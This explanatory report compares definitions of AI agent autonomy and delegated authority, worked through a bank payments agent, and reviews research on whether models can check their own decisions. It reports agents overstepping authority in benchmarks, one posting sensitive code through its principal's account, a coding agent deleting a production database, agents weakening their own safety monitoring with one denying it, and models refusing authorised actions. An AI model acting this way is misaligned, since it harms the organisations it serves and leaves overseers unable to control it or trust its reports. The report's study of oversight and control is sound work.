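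Tan sets four conditions for an AI-native system. The system must be self-rewriting in the strong form. An AI must control which decider is used at each decision point below the design level. Every revision must pass a verification procedure, with a non-AI fallback kept ready. People must keep control of the purpose, the objective and the invariants. Tan therefore leaves people in control of almost exactly what a system must change to count as autonomous under ISO's definition.

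### The payments agent's powers, level by level

The bank's agent has four powers beyond reading and scoring. The table adds two others for contrast:

| Power | Level | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Release one payment | Runtime | None |
| Retry one failed lookup | Runtime | None |
| Raise the retry limit for all later lookups | Policy | Self-tuning |
| Move the risk threshold from 40 to 50 | Policy | Self-tuning |
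| Drop the age of the recipient's account from the screening rule | Implementation | Self-rewriting |
| Replace the single score with separate scores for payer and recipient | Design | Self-architecting |

The grades apply in their strong form only if the agent decides when to act. If staff ask for a new threshold every quarter and the agent calculates it, the agent is self-tuning in the weak form.

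Dropping the account's age from the rule counts as implementation because the rule still takes in a payment and gives the rest of the system a score from 0 to 100. Giving the rule a new source of data would be a design change, since Tan classes any addition to what a decider can observe as design. The agent could therefore have authority to ignore information it already receives but not to collect more.

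Tan's grades separate agents that Feng and colleagues' scale puts at the same level. Of the two Level 4 versions described earlier, the one with a fixed threshold has no grade on Tan's scale, while the one that raises its own threshold is self-tuning. An agent that asks before every release but edits its screening rule is at Level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale and self-rewriting on Tan's.

The scheme handles human approval less well. Tan counts a level towards a system's range only if the system can adapt at that level without human intervention, and defines the weak forms by who starts a revision. An agent that starts its own revisions but waits for a person to approve them is not clearly weak or strong. Since many companies will want this arrangement, anyone who uses the grades should record who approves a change as well as who starts it.

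### How self-tuning fails silently

Suppose the screening rule relies heavily on the age of the recipient's account, and fraudsters start buying accounts that are several years old. Fraudulent payments now score between 10 and 35, and so do most honest ones. The agent releases both kinds if the threshold is 40 and holds both if it is 10. No threshold in between separates them, but the agent can keep adjusting it and logging a reason each time, while the fraud reports take weeks to arrive.

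Tan calls this saturation. The world has changed so much that no available setting will restore performance. The failure is silent because the agent has authority only to choose the threshold, while the level above decides whether a threshold on this score is still the right method.

Tan writes that a self-tuning system "cannot even represent its own inadequacy", which is true of a program whose only output is a number. An agent built on a language model, however, could well write in its log that the threshold no longer helps. If somebody reads the log, the bank can let the agent report this without letting it rewrite the rule.

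Tan requires a self-rewriting system to have an escalation detector, which triggers a rewrite on evidence that tuning has stopped working. Tan describes it as "a decision procedure over the adequacy of decision procedures" but does not give an algorithm. At the bank, a simple version could test every threshold from 0 to 100 each week on the previous month's payments, once staff had confirmed which were fraudulent. If no threshold would have stopped half the fraud while holding fewer than one honest payment in twenty, the detector would trigger a rewrite of the screening rule.

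Even this version depends on confirmed fraud reports, so it would be weeks late. Tan considers escalation detection the most valuable unsolved part of an AI-native system, and harder than the task it guards. An attacker who controls part of the workload can also set off the detector on purpose or steer what the AI writes next. For example, fraudsters could send a series of small, odd payments to make account age look useless, then profit once the agent stopped using it.

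### What a fallback can guarantee

Every rewrite then has to pass the verification procedure. Tan lists validation suites, checks that the invariants still hold, replays of recorded workloads, and adversarial probes, which are inputs chosen to make the new code fail. These tests cannot cover everything, so the system also keeps an older, verified program that contains no AI and can take over. Tan claims that the combined system can therefore do no worse than this fallback would at its worst, however poor the new program is.

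The idea comes from the Simplex architecture in control engineering, which combines a high-performance controller, a simpler, high-assurance controller, and a module that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the learning-based controller has authority only while monitored safety conditions hold, and the verified controller takes over when they are about to fail. The bank's fallback could be the original screening rule with its threshold of 40, or an instruction to hold everything for staff.

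Tan limits the claim to switches that are bounded and reversible, and in which the new version does not corrupt data that the old one relies on. The last condition is easy to break. If the agent's new rule marks some recipients as trusted in the bank's records, and the old rule reads those marks, returning to the old rule does not restore the agent's old behaviour.

In control engineering, *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) also requires a safety case to analyse what the two controllers share, including sensors, power, memory and failure modes. Both of the bank's screening rules, for example, read the same customer records, so an error in those records could make both fail. The paper also requires the safety case to show that the decision module detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe.

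Timing is the most serious problem for the bank. A fallback can help only from a state where recovery is still possible, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that the hard part of designing a safe switch is identifying those states. The bank can recover a released payment until the hourly batch leaves, but often not afterwards.

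If the new rule can lose at most *r* euros an hour, and *t* hours pass before the switch, the total loss can reach *r* × *t* + *F*, where *F* is the worst loss under the fallback from then on. At 200,000 euros an hour, a detector that takes three hours allows a loss of 600,000 euros before the fallback takes over. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for a cache, where a bad choice wastes a little time, than for an agent whose actions nobody can undo.

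### Evidence for a grade

Tan wants developers to support any grade they claim with a certificate, a record that others can audit. For self-tuning, the certificate is a log of each change in the workload, the AI's policy change in response, and the outcome. For self-rewriting, it contains the differences between the old and new code, the test results, the evidence that triggered the rewrite, and the retained fallback. An ordinary code review can check this. For self-architecting, the AI must supply the new design, a new verification procedure, and an argument that the procedure still protects the invariants.

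A change to the agent can invalidate one of Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates, whereas under Tan's scheme each revision adds to the evidence. If an agent adjusts its threshold every hour, reviewers can inspect the tuning log instead of recertifying the agent each time. But they may read the log only after the payments have gone out, so it does not prevent a bad adjustment.

### The ancestor: autonomic computing

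More than twenty years ago, computer scientists were separating the part of a system that does the work from the part that adjusts it. IBM introduced the term "autonomic computing" in 2001 for systems that manage themselves. Huebscher and McCann explain in a survey of the field that the name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates breathing, digestion and pupil size without conscious attention. The aim was to spare administrators from continually making similar small adjustments.

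In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Kephart and Chess described systems that manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. In *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart also assumes that people specify the high-level objectives, much as Tan leaves the purpose to people.

The basic unit in IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) pairs a managed element, which does the work, with an autonomic manager. In a loop, the manager monitors the element, analyses the results, plans a change and executes it, drawing on shared knowledge at each step. In a bank, such a manager would collect fraud reports, work out whether losses were rising, choose a new threshold and write it into the payments software.

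*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes the same division in current terms. The managed system deals with what users want, and the managing system deals with how the managed system should adapt. This is close to the distinction between occupancy and revision authority. Tan judges that autonomic computing and later work on self-driving databases and networks reached self-tuning at most, because the manager could change settings but not write a new program.

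Today's agents also run in a loop, and *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) traces its structure to the autonomic loop. The resemblance can mislead, because an autonomic manager's loop changes another component, while an agent's loop usually works on a task. When the payments agent retries a lookup, it monitors, analyses, plans and executes, but the agent itself is unchanged when it handles the next payment.

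Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, objects that the autonomic loop does not separate responsibility for planning from responsibility for execution. Goujon argues that if the part that plans a change can also carry it out, nobody can guarantee anything about how it is governed, and that a probabilistic planner makes the separation necessary. Goujon proposes adding a validation step between planning and execution, run by a separate, deterministic layer. The book is a conceptual design and reports no measurements, but its objection is sound. Tan's verification procedure fills the same gap for changes to code.

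### Where the definition runs into trouble

The line between policy and implementation depends on what the designers choose to treat as code. If the bank's developers write the weight of account age into the screening program, removing that weight is an implementation change. If they keep the weights in a settings file, the agent can set that weight to zero, which has the same effect on payments but counts as a policy change.

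Tan accepts that the line is a convention and sees this as an advantage, because designers can move the decisions that change fastest to the level where revising them takes the least effort and verification is lightest. For a supervisor, the same freedom is a loophole. If a developer moves the whole screening rule into a settings file, the agent counts as self-tuning rather than self-rewriting and gets lighter checks, even though it can still do as much to a payment.

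Agents built on language models make the loophole wider, because much of their behaviour depends on a prompt, which is only text. If the bank treats the prompt as a setting, an agent that adds the line "when in doubt, release" has formally made a policy change, even though it has reversed the bank's attitude to risk. The bank can avoid this by classifying prompts and saved notes as code. Staff should make and control that classification, because a self-architecting system would have authority to change it too.

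An agent can also do great harm without revising anything. Suppose a database fault returns blank risk data, the screening rule scores every blank as zero, and the agent releases 300 fraudulent payments. When the fault clears, the agent is unchanged. It has no grade on Tan's scale and is not autonomous by ISO's definition. Tan could fairly reply that the grades describe how a system changes over time, not how dangerous it is. But a bank that relied on them alone would put its strictest controls on the threshold and might put none on the size of a payment. The bank also has to limit what the agent can do in a single task and know which of those actions it can reverse.

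Tan raises the difficulty at the top of the scale: "Who checks the checker after the checker is rewritten?" Engineers write verification tests for a particular design. The bank's tests feed in old payments and compare the resulting scores with the expected ones. If the agent replaces the single score with separate scores for payer and recipient, those tests no longer run, and someone has to write new ones. If the agent writes them, it controls the verdict on its own redesign, so the validation is no longer external.

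Tan answers that people must be able to audit the new verification procedure, which limits any redesign to what they can understand. The bank could make the audit easier by keeping some tests that do not depend on the design. For example, staff could replay last year's payments through the redesigned system and add up the money that would have reached accounts they now know to be fraudulent. That test works whether the design uses one score, two or none, as long as the agent cannot edit the records or the total.

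## Autonomy as authority an organisation delegates

The grades in *Defining AI-Native Systems* record which of its own decisions an agent can change, but not who gave it that authority, on whose behalf it decides, or who must answer for a wrong decision. Suppose two banks install the same payments agent with the same settings. One has a written policy that lets the agent release payments up to 10,000 euros and makes the head of payments answerable for them. At the other, an engineer switched the agent on during a staff shortage, and nobody has decided what it may do. The software behaves identically at both banks, but on a third view of autonomy the two agents differ, because only the first has authority delegated by its institution.

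The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), which advised the US Department of Defense, is an early official statement of this view. It says that autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity" to act within specific boundaries. It also requires an autonomous system to be able to put together and choose between courses of action, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. Software that follows rules with no room for deviation is only automated, so a bank could not make a fixed screening rule autonomous by signing a policy for it.

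### Seven features, and agreement on one

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has since developed the institutional side of the argument. In CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a brief from January 2026, Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen compare how leading firms define AI agents. They check each definition for seven features:

- autonomy, meaning that the system can act by itself on guidance;
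- reliance on a large language model;
- learning from feedback;
- short-term or long-term memory;
- planning, or breaking a request into subtasks;
- collaboration with people or other systems;
- perception of the external environment.

Autonomy is the only feature that all the firms require, but they disagree about what it involves. IBM and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describe a spectrum from simple agents that follow strict rules to agents that update their behaviour from past actions. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots. McKinsey appears to include them, since it says that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet already knows a rudimentary agent. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) extended the comparison to public bodies and regulators. They examined eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and reported technical inaccuracies in every definition.

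Loose definitions let vendors mislead buyers. CSIS warns in a brief that a vendor can call basic automation an "agent" to make a modest tool look transformational, or call a powerful system an "assistant" to avoid scrutiny. A defence agency that orders "agentic capabilities" without specifying them could receive a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than the agency realised. This is a plausible forecast, but the brief cites no purchase that went wrong this way.

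### Three lenses and six questions

CSIS traces the disagreement to three philosophical views of agency, and argues that each leads supervisors to look for risk in a different place.

The *internalist* view treats agency as a property of a bounded technical system. The brief's example is a surveillance drone that identifies a target and selects a sensor using only its own recognition software. On this view, the risk lies in the model, so supervisors rely on benchmarks, robustness tests and technical guardrails. The *embodied* view holds that agency depends on interaction with an environment. A navy testing an undersea vehicle cares less about its software's logic than about whether it can cope with unpredictable currents, so supervisors use field trials and certification. The *relational* view locates agency in the relationships between technology, people and institutions. It would suit the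 analysis of a tool that changes how a military staff generates options and delegates authority.

CSIS prefers the relational view for defence, where AI systems will usually work inside command structures. A planning assistant could pass every benchmark and still reduce debate about the course of action, or leave it unclear whether staff officers or the system are responsible for a flawed plan. CSIS keeps the other two views for narrower jobs, such as testing a model or certifying a vehicle.

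An official can apply the relational view by filling in answers to six questions. The right-hand column gives the answers for the bank that has a written policy.

| Subject | Question | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the workflow | Does the system generate options, route information or execute decisions? | It executes releases and routes the remaining payments to staff |
| Delegated authority | What can it initiate alone, and what needs human approval? | It can release up to 10,000 euros alone |
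| Teaming | Does it work with people, with other agents, or both? | It works with one employee |
| Accountability | Who is responsible when it acts? | The head of payments |
| Timing | How do earlier design and workflow choices shape its output? | A threshold chosen at installation still affects today's releases |
| Human practice | Which human routines does it disrupt, and how? | Staff no longer see most small payments |

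The last two rows cover matters that a list of permissions would miss. If staff stop seeing small payments, for example, they may become worse at recognising fraud in the large ones.

CSIS wants US defence agencies to require these classifications for new programmes. Vendors would supply "agent capability sheets", and tests would become more demanding as autonomy and access to critical systems increased. Evaluators would also measure how agents affect the quality and speed of an organisation's decisions. The brief gives no method for turning the six answers into a decision about what to permit. In a separate briefing, the Defense Science Board recommended abandoning efforts to define levels of autonomy. But a company that must approve many agents needs some repeatable procedure.

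### ExxonMobil's two scales

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Haining Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, offers such a procedure. It assigns each system an autonomous capability level (C1 to C5) for what the system can technically do and an allowed autonomy level (A1 to A5) for what the company authorises it to do. The allowed level depends on how much accountability the company is willing to assume.

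| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | Typical failure at the allowed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | Performs a local task when a person invokes it | One faulty result, which that person corrects |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise people | Recommends, while people carry out every action | Bad advice that makes a human decision worse |
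| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that people define | Carries out a workflow under supervision | An unwanted action, limited by supervision and reversibility |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a set goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each action | An error in the design or specification |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation | Makes and executes decisions within authorised policies | A breakdown in governance or accountability |

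C3 and C4 agents differ in how much of the work people define. A C3 agent asked to "analyze this dataset" can write and run the code. A C4 agent asked to "build a market analysis report" can find the data itself and revise its own draft.

On the allowed scale, the main boundary lies between A3 and A4. At A3, each action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with a way to mitigate the harm. A coding agent that commits changes to source control can meet this condition because developers can restore the earlier version. An agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process cannot reverse its actions, so they need human approval or a way to mitigate the harm. At A4, people no longer oversee individual steps, and actions may be irreversible. The company expects most of its agents to operate at A1 to A3.

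A flowchart connects the two scales:

1. Reviewers assess the capability of the whole system, since several agents together may do more than any one of them.
2. That capability sets a ceiling. A C3 system can be allowed A3 at most.
3. Reviewers choose an allowed level under the ceiling by considering impact, reversibility, accountability and available safeguards.
4. They ask whether the risk is acceptable, using the company's existing risk questionnaires. If it is not, they consider a lower level.
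5. The process ends at A1. If the risk is unacceptable even there, the developers must redesign the application before anyone deploys it.

A system's capability therefore limits how much autonomy the company can allow it, but the company still decides how much to allow. A C4 system held at A2 has less freedom than a C3 system allowed A3. The company can also raise or lower the allowed level as its safeguards change, without reassessing the system's capability.

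The ceiling makes sense for agents that do varied work, but it suits narrow software poorly. A pattern-recognition model is at C1, so it may act only when a person invokes it. Yet the Defense Science Board reported in 2016 that the US card industry monitored more than 1,200 transactions a second with automated tools that identified fraud within 10 milliseconds. Nobody could invoke such a tool separately for each transaction. The rule works only if switching the tool on counts as invoking it, but then "hands on" would be a strange description of A1.

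The same label can also have different definitions, so a supplier and a customer could both write "A3" in a contract and mean different things. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, an A3 agent takes consequential actions autonomously within a bounded authority, and an A4 agent can also delegate some of that authority to other agents. ExxonMobil's A3 agent, by contrast, works under supervision.

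### Two systems held below their ceiling

ExxonMobil applied the framework to two of its deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that takes in real-time readings from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent has one specialist agent locate the gap and another diagnose its cause from the job logs, then starts a repair job. Each specialist is at C3 and typically reasons for only three or four steps. The reviewers placed the combined system at C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates the specialists. It falls short of C5 because it does not continuously monitor and adapt itself.

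The company allows this system A3. A badly run backfill, which fills in missing historical data, can corrupt other data pipelines, degrade data without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. A person therefore monitors outcomes and approves consequential actions. The reviewers considered A3 acceptable because staff can check outputs against the true state of the data, the system's chains of reasoning are short, and repairs are reversible. The system also passes the user's identity to each tool, limits how often a loop can repeat, and keeps audit records that nobody can alter. The company considers A2 a workable alternative, in which the system recommends repairs and people run them.

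These reasons partly conflict, because a repair is reversible in practice only if somebody notices that it went wrong, and silent damage to data is one of the dangers the company lists. The audit records would help staff undo the damage once they found it.

The other system helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who must review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. It queries databases, searches operating procedures, reads engineering drawings, and runs physics-based calculations to size equipment. The reviewers placed it at C3 because its supervising agent follows an established workflow and sends each question to one specialist. The company allows it only A2, so it advises but takes no action on physical or production systems.

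The limit is stricter because nobody can verify the system's outputs against an independent record of the truth, wrongly sized equipment is hard to correct once it is installed down a well, and correct interpretation often depends on engineers' tacit knowledge. At A2, a failure produces a flawed recommendation, which an engineer may catch, and the engineer remains accountable for the decision. The company may allow A3 for small, reversible subtasks as its verification tools improve.

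An agent can still influence a decision when a person has the final say. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) describes systems in which a human may decide but the agent substantially shapes the options. For example, an engineer who can reject an assistant's recommended pump size still cannot weigh a warning in a field report that the assistant never retrieved, unless somebody reads the report separately.

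Both cases show that reviewers can apply the framework and give specific reasons. Because the paper compares no failure rates between levels, the cases are not evidence that the lower levels prevented any harm. The paper also leaves to future work the question of how much judgements would vary between reviewers.

### Writing the delegation down first

A definition of autonomy as delegated authority is no use to an auditor if it lets an organisation decide after the fact what it delegated. In hindsight, an organisation can describe almost any arrangement as delegation. If the agent at the bank with no policy clears the queue safely for a year, the bank's managers can say they trusted it all along, but if it releases a fraudulent payment, they can say they never authorised such releases.

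Defenders of the view can answer this by requiring a written delegation before the agent acts. CSIS's capability sheets would do this for a whole system. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do it for single tasks in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using what they call an authorization contract. The contract is a triple *A* = (*I*, *C*, *O*), where *I* is the principal's instruction, *C* the set of criteria for completing the task, and *O* a set of actions outside the authorisation. An agent completes the task if it satisfies at least one criterion in *C*, and oversteps if it performs any action in *O*.

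Whether an agent completes its task and whether it stays within its authority are separate questions. In one test, the principal asked an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent found the correct fix, but it exceeded its authority by posting sensitive code on the forum through the principal's account.

This makes delegation testable when somebody can list the forbidden actions in advance. It helps less with open-ended work, where an agent may do something nobody thought to prohibit.

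### Limits that an agent can exceed

An agent may cross even a clear written limit if it has the technical means. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents overstepping. They ran each task with every combination of four models, two reasoning-effort settings and three agent harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment did not block the forbidden actions, but every task could be completed without them.

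Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the environment contained malicious instructions (17.6%). A bank that defended its agent only against attackers would therefore miss many cases of overstepping.

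The 19.2% figure shows that an instruction alone is a weak limit, but it does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks around situations known to cause trouble. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the principal before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not. The simulated principal refused any forbidden action that an agent proposed, which may explain part of the difference, but agents may also have consulted it more often on easier tasks.

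An agent can also fail its principal by doing too little. A payments agent that held every payment would never exceed its authority, but it would be useless. *DelegationBench* (2026) points out that AuthorizationBench measures only overreach, and cites work by Yang and colleagues in which models often refused authorised actions that looked risky.

An agent's technical access can exceed the authority an organisation has delegated to it. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. It deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, which nobody had delegated it the power to do. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*,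 the agent used an access token that PocketOS had created for routine work on internet domains. The company did not know that the token could also delete production data, and its last available backup was three months old.

Agents can weaken the controls meant to detect such breaches. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

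The best reply is that organisations should build the delegation into their software. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes that a system permit an action at run time only when a bounded delegation and a valid scope explicitly justify it. The system would also check the chain of delegations behind each request. These checks would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if they had treated working on domains and deleting data as separate powers.

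Somebody still has to define those powers correctly. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that deploying an agent creates a new authority over the agent's design, and that decisions about engineering, procurement and vendor configuration often spread this authority across a company. It asks who controls the records an agent consults to see whether it may act. At the bank, the engineer who issues access tokens may have more influence over the powers the agent actually receives than the manager who signed the policy.

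### Companies that grade their own agents

A company that assigns its own autonomy levels can benefit from either a high or a low one. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes letters in which Tesla told California regulators that the feature it sold as "Full Self-Driving" would remain at SAE Level 2, even after full release. Suggesting a higher level helped Tesla sell the feature, while Level 2 kept it in the category of driver assistance. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* announces the state vehicle regulator's decision that the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading.

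ExxonMobil has more reason than a vendor to grade honestly, because it uses these systems itself and would bear much of the cost of a damaged well or a corrupted database. That reason is weaker where workers, neighbours or customers would bear the harm. Trained risk advisers inside the company can catch careless grading, but they answer to the same management.

Outside review is the obvious remedy. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue their autonomy certificates, and CSIS proposes that government, rather than vendors, set the categories. A reviewer would need access to the actual permissions as well as the policy document, because a review of only the written instructions at PocketOS would have missed the token.

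### One agent under three definitions

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) rejects the delegation view and calls an agent autonomous only when no principal retains authority over it. By this definition, if an owner can revoke or override the agent's goals, the agent is delegated, not autonomous, however long it runs alone. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* also warns against equating delegated authority with autonomy. The dispute is partly about terminology, but a bank that reports its agent's "autonomy" has to choose one meaning.

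Suppose the payments agent releases sums up to 10,000 euros by itself and asks the employee about larger ones. Its risk threshold is fixed. Released payments wait for the hourly batch, and the employee monitors the batch and can cancel any payment in it. The table lists grades for this arrangement, then for versions with one thing changed at a time.

| Arrangement | Acting without the user | Authority to revise itself | Delegated authority |
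|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Level 4 | None | A3 |
| The agent asks before every release | Level 1 | None | A3 |
| The agent may also move its own threshold | Level 4 | Self-tuning | A3 |
| Small payments leave at once and are irrecoverable | Level 4 | None | A4 |

Each change alters only one classification. If the agent asks before every release, it drops to Level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale but stays at A3 on ExxonMobil's, where A3 requires either approval or reversibility. If it controls the threshold, it becomes self-tuning but stays at A3 because staff can still cancel payments. Sending the money at once changes neither the employee's role nor the agent's settings, but it removes the reversibility that A3 requires. The flowchart would probably rule out this change, since an agent that reviews payments by a set procedure looks like a C3 system and could not go above A3.

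In every row, the agent would count as automated under ISO's standard, because its goal and field of use never change, and as delegated under *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, because the bank can always withdraw the agent's authority.

The definitions also differ when software allows what policy forbids. Suppose the bank's policy forbids the agent to move its threshold, but the agent has write access to the settings file. Moving the threshold is a breach on the delegation view. The employee's role is unchanged, so the agent stays at Level 4. How Tan's definition applies is unclear, because it describes revision authority as what a system is *permitted* to change but grades a system by the levels at which it *can* adapt without human intervention. The bank can remove the ambiguity by withdrawing the write access, or by authorising the change and naming the person who will answer for it.

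## Whether a system can check its own decisions

Suppose the bank authorises its payments agent to move the risk threshold and makes the head of payments answerable for the results. The bank must still decide what, if anything, should check the agent's decisions before they take effect. The simplest option is for the agent to check its own decisions. Before it releases a payment or saves a new threshold, it could reread its reasoning and correct any mistakes it finds.

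When the component that makes a decision also checks it, the check does not count as external validation, but it may still catch many mistakes. If the agent reliably found its own errors, an outside check would add cost and delay for little benefit. The main objection to relying on self-checks is that whatever caused the agent to make a mistake may also keep it from noticing the mistake.

### Where the criticism comes from

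Many self-correcting agents use a method called Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, describe this kind of reflection as an inner loop. The agent evaluates what it has done so far and revises its behaviour through written feedback, without any change to the model's weights. A simple version takes three prompts:

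1. The model answers a question.
2. It reviews its answer and writes down any problems.
3. It answers the question again with that feedback in front of it.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, sorts such loops by the source of the criticism, which may be the model itself, an external tool or another model. The source matters because some feedback contains information the agent did not have. If the payments agent mistypes an account number, the bank's database returns an error that no such account exists, and the agent can correct the number. A compiler also provides new information when it reports an undefined variable, as does a test when it reports that a function returned 12 instead of 10.

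An agent that only rereads its own decision gets no new information. It may still catch a slip in its arithmetic, but if it does not know that a supplier changed its name last month, rereading will not help. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about errors that come from gaps in a model's knowledge.

Outside signals are also limited to what they test. The database can confirm that an account exists, but not that its owner is honest.

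### Correction without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the three-step loop with and without outside help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and commonsense questions (CommonSenseQA).

| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With the answer key |
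|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

In the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model had the right answer, so the model could not go on to replace it with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues found that earlier reports of successful self-correction, including Reflexion's, had relied on answer keys. Without them, the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and they often changed right answers to wrong ones. The bank has no answer key when it releases a payment, so the middle column is closer to its situation.

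Those models are now three years old. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models and counted the wrong answers they corrected separately from the correct answers they spoiled. An unaided second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. It also produced some large gains. In arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 answers and spoiled 44, but it had started with so few correct answers that those 44 were 19.1% of them.

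Zhang's accounting explains why good models have more to lose. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *R* the share of wrong answers that the second pass repairs, and *H* the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − *a*) × *R* − *a* × *H*.

Suppose the payments agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, so *a* is 0.99. If self-review fixes half of the wrong decisions and spoils 1% of the correct ones, it fixes 50 and spoils 99. To break even, it could spoil at most about one in 200 correct decisions.

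The bank can reduce this risk by limiting what self-review may change. If a second pass can stop a release but never start one, its mistakes will delay honest customers but will not send money to fraudsters.

### Training a model to check itself

Developers have since trained models to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a mathematics benchmark. It solved 52.6% of problems at the first attempt but only 41.4% after trying to correct itself. Training it on examples of corrections helped very little. They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, with an extra reward when the second attempt improved on the first. Across two Gemini models, this improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points in mathematics and 9.1 in coding. Much of the gain in mathematics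 came from the model changing correct answers to wrong ones less often.

Models can also learn to check themselves without such a targeted reward. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-verification and backtracking emerged in DeepSeek-R1 from reinforcement learning alone. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this ability by planting errors in models' reasoning. Every model sometimes recovered, but only R1 avoided a meaningful drop in its success rate. The other models' success rates fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points.

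The best result for self-checking comes from mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write and assess a proof tended to declare it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They corrected this in several steps:

1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict those scores.
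2. A verifier can predict a low score correctly while inventing the flaws behind it, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed.
3. They trained the proof-writing model to assess each of its own proofs. The quality of the proof made up 76% of its reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment 24%, so the model gained by admitting an error.

The finished model wrote, criticised and revised its proofs without a separate verifier. Human experts judged that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proof. The evidence that repeated self-correction improved the proofs is weaker, because the lab scored them with its own verifier.

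This shows that a model can become a useful critic of its own work, but both projects still relied on outside judgement. Kumar and colleagues used an answer checker during training, and Shao and colleagues began with scores from mathematicians. Proofs are also unusually well suited to self-checking, because a proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it. Whether a payment is fraudulent, by contrast, depends on facts about the payer and recipient that may not appear anywhere in the agent's reasoning.

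### Mistakes that coding agents miss

Software is closer to the bank's problem, because code can look right and still fail to do what the customer wanted. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten current coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests made from the histories of 140 software projects. Each request in a chain built on the code the agent had already written. The agents could write and run their own tests, and they submitted their work when they believed it was finished. Hidden tests based on the original developers' work then graded each submission, but the agents never saw the results.

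On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, with rates from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. They usually submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of missing a mistake. When they missed one, they started the next request from broken code and failed it about twice as often.

An agent that misreads a request can easily write a test that repeats the mistake. For example, if the payments agent applies the 10,000-euro limit to each payment when the bank meant it to apply to each customer per day, the agent's tests will pass even though the limit is wrong. A test is an independent check only if something other than the agent determines what counts as passing.

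Cuadron and Gupta also asked models to judge finished code without telling them who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The code was not always the reviewer's own, so this figure shows that the models were poor reviewers in general, not that they were especially bad at spotting their own errors.

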